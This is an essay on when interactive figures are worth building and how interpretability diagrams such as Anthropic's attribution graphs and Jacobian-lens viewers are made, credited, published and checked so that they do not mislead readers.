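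An interactive figure makes more sense when readers need to see how a result changes and there are too many cases to print. Two settings with ten values each give 100 combinations. With a slider, as Snyder and colleagues describe, a reader can make a prediction, test it, and revise their understanding if the result is a surprise. If the author can't say what readers are likely to predict wrongly, the slider probably isn't worth building. The slider should also convey a main point of the article, since Conlen's readers mostly ignored the extras.

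A full interactive article needs a stronger case. It is most likely to be worth the work when several ideas of this kind build on one another, many people will need them for years, and those people would otherwise have to work them out from difficult papers. AI has reduced the work enough to make more of these articles worth trying. But an author who doesn't have time to check every figure and test the explanation on readers would do better to publish one good interactive figure in an otherwise static article.

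*Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) suggests that researchers could also spread the cost of an interactive figure by embedding it in their own articles, as programmers reuse code. A figure explaining t-SNE, for instance, could appear in any article that uses the method. The figure would then reach more readers, which would make the cost of building it easier to justify. Any mistake in it would also appear in all of those articles, so someone would have to maintain the shared copy.

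Some readers of any interactive article won't be able to use its controls. Animation can make people feel sick, some figures are awkward on small screens, and interactive graphics often work badly with the screen readers that blind people use. Conlen built a tool called Fidyll that addresses part of this by producing several versions of an article from one source, including a page with little motion, a PDF, and a video with narration and subtitles. The PDF has an appendix showing the figures under different settings, so that its readers get the same information. Three controls with ten settings each would need 1,000 images, so Fidyll lets authors select the ones that matter. Screen readers remained a problem, and Conlen recommended adding written descriptions of the graphics.

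Static images also reduce upkeep. For an article about a climate model, Fidyll ran the model in advance for all 22 settings that readers could choose, which took just under an hour on a laptop. Moving the slider only switches between saved images, so the figure will keep working even if nobody can run the model any more. This method suits figures with a few settings. A figure that lets readers type anything needs a live model, so its authors need a plan for who will pay for it and what readers will see when it stops.

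## What follows for explaining interpretability research?

Interpretability teams often have to build an interactive viewer to read their own results. Much of the programming is therefore done by the time they write an article, and giving readers a version of the same tool takes relatively little extra work. But a viewer that suits a specialist may overwhelm someone who wants to understand one finding, and a simpler figure may give that person a false idea of how the model works.

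### From millions of connections to one diagram

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a good example in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output when a model answered one prompt. A feature is a pattern inside a model that researchers treat as standing for something, such as a city name.

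A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct route operated alongside this one.

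To make such a graph, the researchers first needed parts they could label. A model's own neurons are hard to label because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with features that are easier to interpret. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, but only a couple of hundred were active on a typical word.

The strength of a connection from one feature to another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is the weight of the link between them. A feature's total input is the sum of the connections into it, so the researchers can calculate how much came from each source. This works only because they hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why.

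Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph by tracing influence back from the answer. Suppose the Dallas features supply 60 percent of the input to the Texas features, which supply half of the input to the answer. That route carries 30 percent of the influence on the answer. If a matrix A holds all the direct shares, the total influence is A + A² + A³ and so on, with one term for each length of route. The program keeps the features and other points in the graph that account for about 80 percent of this total, a threshold the researchers chose by hand. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and one in 500 connections.

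The result still has hundreds of features and thousands of connections, which researchers use the viewer to make sense of. They can click on a feature to see example text that activates it, follow its strongest connections, and group related features. In one case, the model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group." Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and capitalizations. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three as one.

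Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The right grouping depends on what the figure is meant to explain, as it did in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A researcher should therefore approve any boxes that a designer merges to tidy the diagram.

Both papers give readers the viewer and simplified diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the viewer takes time to learn, and put all their key results in the diagrams so that nobody has to use it. This seems right, since many readers of other interactive articles ignored optional controls, but it also means that most readers will probably see only the simplified version.

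### Who builds the viewers

The contributions statement in *Circuit Tracing* has separate headings for the interactive graph interface, the method, the infrastructure and the case studies. Adam Pearce is the third author and one of eight core contributors. Distill's founders, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, are also authors.

Pearce's role is clearer in a later Anthropic paper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say but may never write. It estimates how a small change in the model's internal state at a given layer would affect its present and future output, averaged over a thousand prompts. For a new prompt, the lens produces a ranked list of words at every position in the text and every layer of the model. In one example, the researchers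 asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. While Claude counted, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done," which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

This is again too much to read as a table. The paper's viewer lets people select a word and see where it ranks across all positions and layers. According to the contributions statement, Pearce and Wes Gurnee built the interactive visualizations and prepared the versions that readers can use. Gurnee was also the paper's first author and led most of the development of the lens, so one of the two people who built the viewer knew the method about as well as anyone could.

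These credits are good evidence that Anthropic treats a visualization engineer's work as part of the research. They are weaker evidence about designers, since neither statement has a heading for design. We also can't tell from them whether the papers would have been worse without this arrangement.

Other people have since built on the first viewer. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs for models with public weights. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the software library. Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges led Decode Research's work to connect it to Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter a prompt and get a graph. The project page for the library, *circuit-tracer*, describes its viewer as the same one used in the original papers.

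About two weeks later, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. They could share a graph by link, and researchers could upload graphs made with other methods or models. In August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users could also change features in the viewer to see how the model responded. The work one team had put into its interface now served many projects. Outsiders still can't regenerate the published graphs of Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights.

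### Where this work appears

Anthropic publishes these papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Distill's editors recommended self-publishing for most such work when they closed the journal. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the programmer Simon Willison was delighted that the March 2025 papers were web pages with interactive diagrams instead of PDFs.

The site also publishes unfinished work. In Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar found features that respond to eyes in written descriptions, in faces made of keyboard characters, and in the code for simple drawings. Anthropic asks readers in the introduction to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. A team can therefore publish an interesting picture early without presenting the result as settled.

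A team that self-publishes has to arrange its own criticism. Ameisen and colleagues thanked more than 30 people for reviewing an early manuscript. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) described several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey before the 2026 paper appeared. They wrote that the paper changed partly in response to their queries. Such review can be thorough, but the authors choose the reviewers and decide which objections to act on.

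A journal would make those decisions instead of the authors. The Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and Riedel had been planning, now has a board of eight senior editors. It began by inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It doesn't suit most work of this kind, because its editors decline, without review, interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A collection of case studies like *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* would probably need to add such a claim.

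The journal also normally requires a preprint in a standard repository, so an author with an interactive article would usually have to prepare a static version too. This resembles the "proxy paper" that Distill's founders wanted to make unnecessary. However, the editors accept work that explains or combines existing results if it is correct, offers real insight, and is among the most valuable things for some alignment researchers to read. An article that combines several interpretability methods into one clear account could qualify. The journal might not accept a study of whether readers misunderstand the article's figures, because it is currently unlikely to review research on how people interact with AI.

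### How a clear figure can mislead

Researchers had good reason to distrust attractive interpretability figures before attribution graphs existed. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualizations on people. Participants looked at images that strongly activated part of a vision model, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Participants were right 82 percent of the time after seeing generated images and 92 percent after seeing ordinary photographs, the study's baseline.

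In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered vision models so that a feature visualization would show an arbitrary picture unrelated to how the model handled normal images. They also found that unaltered models process feature visualizations very differently from photographs. A visualization can therefore look meaningful but reveal little about what the model usually does.

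Both studies concerned vision models, so their figures don't apply to language models. Researchers usually label language model features by reading examples of text, and experts can make mistakes this way too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. They at first thought it stood for any sum ending in 5, because the text that follows usually contains a number ending in 5. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's response to additions of every pair of numbers below 100, which showed that it didn't respond to other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

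Few subjects allow a complete check of feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues expected their labels to be less reliable for features related to refusing requests, which come in many slightly different kinds. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a similar problem in a vision model with several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy an ear they respond to. If a figure labels them all "floppy ear," readers can't tell that the model distinguishes them.

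A graph with correct labels can still omit the step that readers care about. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer, B, to a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. The graph has a beginning, an end and arrows between them, so a reader could easily mistake it for a complete explanation.

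The Jacobian lens carries a different risk because its output is already in words. A reader who sees a list containing "spider," "legs" and "eight" may connect them into a sentence, but the lens doesn't show how the model relates the three ideas. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some lists make no sense, and that those from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Showing only the lists that make sense will make the model's inner activity look much more like ordinary thought.

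The paper's comparison with the brain adds to this temptation. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available across its systems. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, but a week after publication, *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, mentioned headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness. The comparison may have contributed more to those headlines than any figure did, but the episode shows that a careful qualification in the text may not reach people who hear about a striking result secondhand.

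Lindsey and colleagues called their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications." They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the published examples were successes. A reader who sees only the diagrams could reasonably conclude that the method works most of the time.

### Checks a team can run

A team can start by linking every label in a figure to the evidence for it. For a language model, that means the text that activates the feature, including some examples that activate it only weakly. The team should also note in the figure whether a person or an AI system wrote the label. In Lin's example, an older automatic method labeled a feature "citation numbers." A newer method used the text that came next and labeled it "say 8." Someone who saw only the first label would have had no reason to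 doubt it.

A simplified diagram should carry the main warning itself by marking the parts that the method can't explain. Attribution graphs already contain "error nodes," which represent activity that the substitute model fails to reproduce. In one test, Haiku refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. If a diagram left out the error nodes, the refusal would appear to have no cause or the wrong cause.

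The authors could state next to the diagram how many prompts they tried and how many gave a useful result, and include a typical failure. Tarng and colleagues did something similar with a drawing of a dog. When they moved the code for its mouth away from the code for its eyes, the feature for mouths responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Including this result makes the finding less tidy, but readers learn that the feature depends on the order of the code as well as on the shape.

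A figure that shows causes should also yield predictions that the team can test by changing the model's internal activity. If Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. Teams should label and group features before measuring the effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did, so that they can't adjust the diagram to fit the results.

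Such a test can be easier to pass than it looks. Anthropic's method holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predicted effects a few layers away reasonably well, but much worse over longer distances. The model's final answer is therefore the best thing to measure, and the article should report how strongly the team had to change the features to alter that answer.

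An explanation should also include predictions that fail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. They reported both results and warned against reading too much into the first. Leaving out the second would have made the figure more persuasive but less accurate.

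Finally, the team should try the figure on people who don't know the answer. Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge whether their groups of features made sense, but a misleading diagram can also seem to make sense. A better test would be to show readers the diagram, describe a change to the model, and ask them to predict what the model will do. The addition example would work well because readers who confidently predict 92 have learned a neater rule than the one the model follows.

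The team could also give some readers a version of the diagram with a few labels swapped. If those readers find it just as convincing, the diagram's clarity is not evidence that it is right. Someone who didn't draw the diagram should choose the questions, and at least one should cover a case where the explanation fails.
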